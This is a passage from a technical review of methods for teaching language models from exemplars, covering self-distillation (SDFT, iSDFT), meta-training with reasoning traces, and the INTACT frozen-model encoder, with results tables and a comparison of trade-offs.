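| New task | Before training | Fine-tuning | SDFT | Older benchmarks after fine-tuning | Older benchmarks after SDFT |
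|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT taught each task better and caused much less forgetting. One likely reason is that the teacher stays close to the original model. On the tool task, its divergence from that model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

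SDFT also helped with inferences from new facts, a weakness of fine-tuning in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions gave 80%.

SDFT depends on how well the model already learns in context. On chemistry, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as fine-tuning. It also had trouble training a model to reason at length if the model did not already do so. The student sometimes copied irrelevant patterns from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text" when its prompt contained no text.

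### Reasoning models and a teacher that knows the solution

Results for reasoning models conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that came without reasoning traces. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its output by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the output by only 9%.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that a similar method lowered average accuracy on competition mathematics by 0.8 to 6.4 points in all five reasoning models they tested. They then varied the teacher for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

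| Teacher | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself, with the solution | 30.8 |

The same larger teacher helped when it was not given the solution and did harm when it was, so on-policy training itself does not cause the harm. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

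A teacher that has the solution in its prompt rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to reconsider less, even though it will have to work without the solution. Showing the larger teacher the solution cut the student's use of "wait" from 3.79 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens. Kaur and colleagues note that these measurements do not prove that hesitating less caused the lower accuracy.

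The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Medical answers can supply knowledge that a model lacks, whereas hard mathematics benefits from a long search. The losses appeared mainly when models could write 32,000 tokens or more. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models matched or beat the originals. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which gained so much on medicine, also had the smallest loss on mathematics.

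Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, limit the teacher's influence by training the student towards a compromise:

target ∝ student^(1−λ) × teacher^λ

With λ = 1, the target is the teacher, as in SDFT. With λ = ½, Student A's target probability for "27" would be about 0.05, between its own 0.20 and the teacher's 0.01. The method sets λ separately at each token so that the target contains a chosen amount of the teacher's information. It also penalises drift from the original model. It beat SDFT in seven of eight combinations of model and task and matched it in the eighth. On the older benchmarks, 73% of scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best competing method.

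### Training a model to learn from exemplars

Whereas distillation makes exemplars unnecessary, meta-training aims to make a model learn more from them. Each training text is a prompt of exemplars for one task, and the task changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work out the task from the exemplars.

Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, asked how many of these training exemplars should include reasoning traces. They trained small transformers on prompts with 40 examples of an invented function. Each example has four input tokens, from which the function computes four more, one after another. The last token is the answer, and the three before it are the trace, which answer-only examples omit.

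Their recipe varies the share of traces between prompts. If the T training prompts have numbers j from 0 to T − 1, each example in prompt j includes its trace with probability

r(j) = (j/T)^α

The average share of examples with traces is then about 1/(α + 1), which is 100% for α = 0, half for α = 1, and a third for α = 2. Software shuffles the prompts before training, so the share does not rise during training.

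With α = 0, the largest model scored about 93% when all 39 exemplars in a test prompt had traces, but only 18% when none did, even though software forced it to begin a trace of its own. Its training exemplars had always included the intermediate steps, so it probably never learned to infer them from inputs and answers alone. With α = 2, it scored 78% on prompts without traces. This 60-point rise is the relative gain of "up to 300%" in the abstract. Models trained without any traces could not write one at all.

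Kothapalli and colleagues then tested the recipe on Qwen2.5 models, using a hidden rule for transforming random words. Every model scored zero before meta-training. After training on 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached up to 67%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 15%. When the larger model had to reason without traces in its prompt, it was more than twice as accurate with α = 2 as with α = 0.

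They recommend α = 0 or 0.5 for prompts that will contain many traces, and suggest 0.5 or 2 if a model has to handle prompts both with and without traces. They tested only five values of α, on artificial tasks. The test functions came from the same generator as the training functions, so the results do not show that meta-training improves learning from exemplars in general.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) meta-trains a model so that later gradient updates on new information affect it more like reading that information in a prompt. This partly closes the gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

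### A trained module beside a frozen model

Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026), in *INTACT*, leave the language model frozen and train a separate encoder with 107 million parameters. The encoder adds vectors to the model's input:

1. The frozen model processes the question, and the encoder reads the resulting vectors from its last layer.
2. The encoder produces a block of four new vectors, and software appends them to the input.
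3. The frozen model processes the longer input, and the encoder produces the next block. This continues until there are four blocks, or 16 vectors.
4. The frozen model writes the rest of its reasoning and the answer in ordinary words.

The encoder's training begins with a form of context distillation. The teacher is the frozen model given the question and the first few written steps of a solution, and the student is the same model given the encoder's vectors in place of those steps. Training adjusts only the encoder, until the two make similar predictions for the rest of the solution. Reinforcement learning then updates the encoder further by rewarding correct answers, with the model still frozen.

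The table gives GSM8K accuracies as percentages. INTACT and the fine-tuned models in the fourth column were trained on the same collection of short equations.

| Model | Frozen | INTACT | Fine-tuned on short equations | Fine-tuned on full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8 | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 83.6 | 74.2 | 87.3 |
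| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 81.8 |

INTACT improved every frozen model, but fine-tuning on full solutions always did better. More than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain may come from format. Without INTACT, the model often kept writing after it had answered, and just putting the question in its usual chat format raised its score to 78.4%.

The vectors carry information about the particular question. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 70.9% when it was given vectors made for a different question. In a separate test on commonsense questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% alone, 48.5% with one trained set of vectors for all questions, and 61.6% with INTACT.

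Like prompting, INTACT changes the language model's input and leaves its parameters alone. But this input consists of vectors that do not correspond to words, and a trained network computes them anew for each question. Ordinary fine-tuning, including with low-rank adapters, instead changes how the model processes its input. Tire and colleagues did not compare INTACT with exemplars in the prompt, so whether it works better is unknown.

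### What each method gives up

| Method | Can people read what shapes the output? | Can a developer undo it at once? | Does it work through a closed interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars in the prompt | Yes | Yes, by deleting them | Yes |
| Context distillation and SDFT | Only the source material, not the new parameters | Only with a saved original or a detachable adapter | Only if the provider offers suitable training |
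| Meta-training | The exemplars, but not the effect of training | The exemplars yes, the training only as above | Only if the provider offers suitable training |
| INTACT | No | Yes, by removing the encoder | No, it needs the model's internal vectors |

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a simple kind of distillation in which the developer samples answers from the teacher and trains the student on them as text. This needs only ordinary supervised training, so a provider's fine-tuning service could do it if the service supports the model. On-policy methods also need the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student wrote, and many services do not supply those probabilities.

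Further distillation can gradually replace what a model learned from earlier distillation. Snell and colleagues taught a model to perform four tasks according to a number in the prompt, then reassigned the numbers and distilled again. The model reached 70% accuracy with the new numbers, compared with 81% for the teacher. This worked well only when the training data paired each number with inputs from all four tasks. Otherwise, the model largely ignored the number and chose the task based on the kind of input.

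Restoring the original prompt after distillation can reduce accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled instructions, game hints and general problem-solving advice into several models, then put them back in the prompt. In 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell and the models got many problems wrong that they had solved without the prompt. Standard distillation trains the student model only without the prompt, so it does not keep the model's behaviour stable when the prompt is restored. Adding a penalty for differences between the model's outputs with and without the prompt reduced these new errors in 12 of the 14 combinations.
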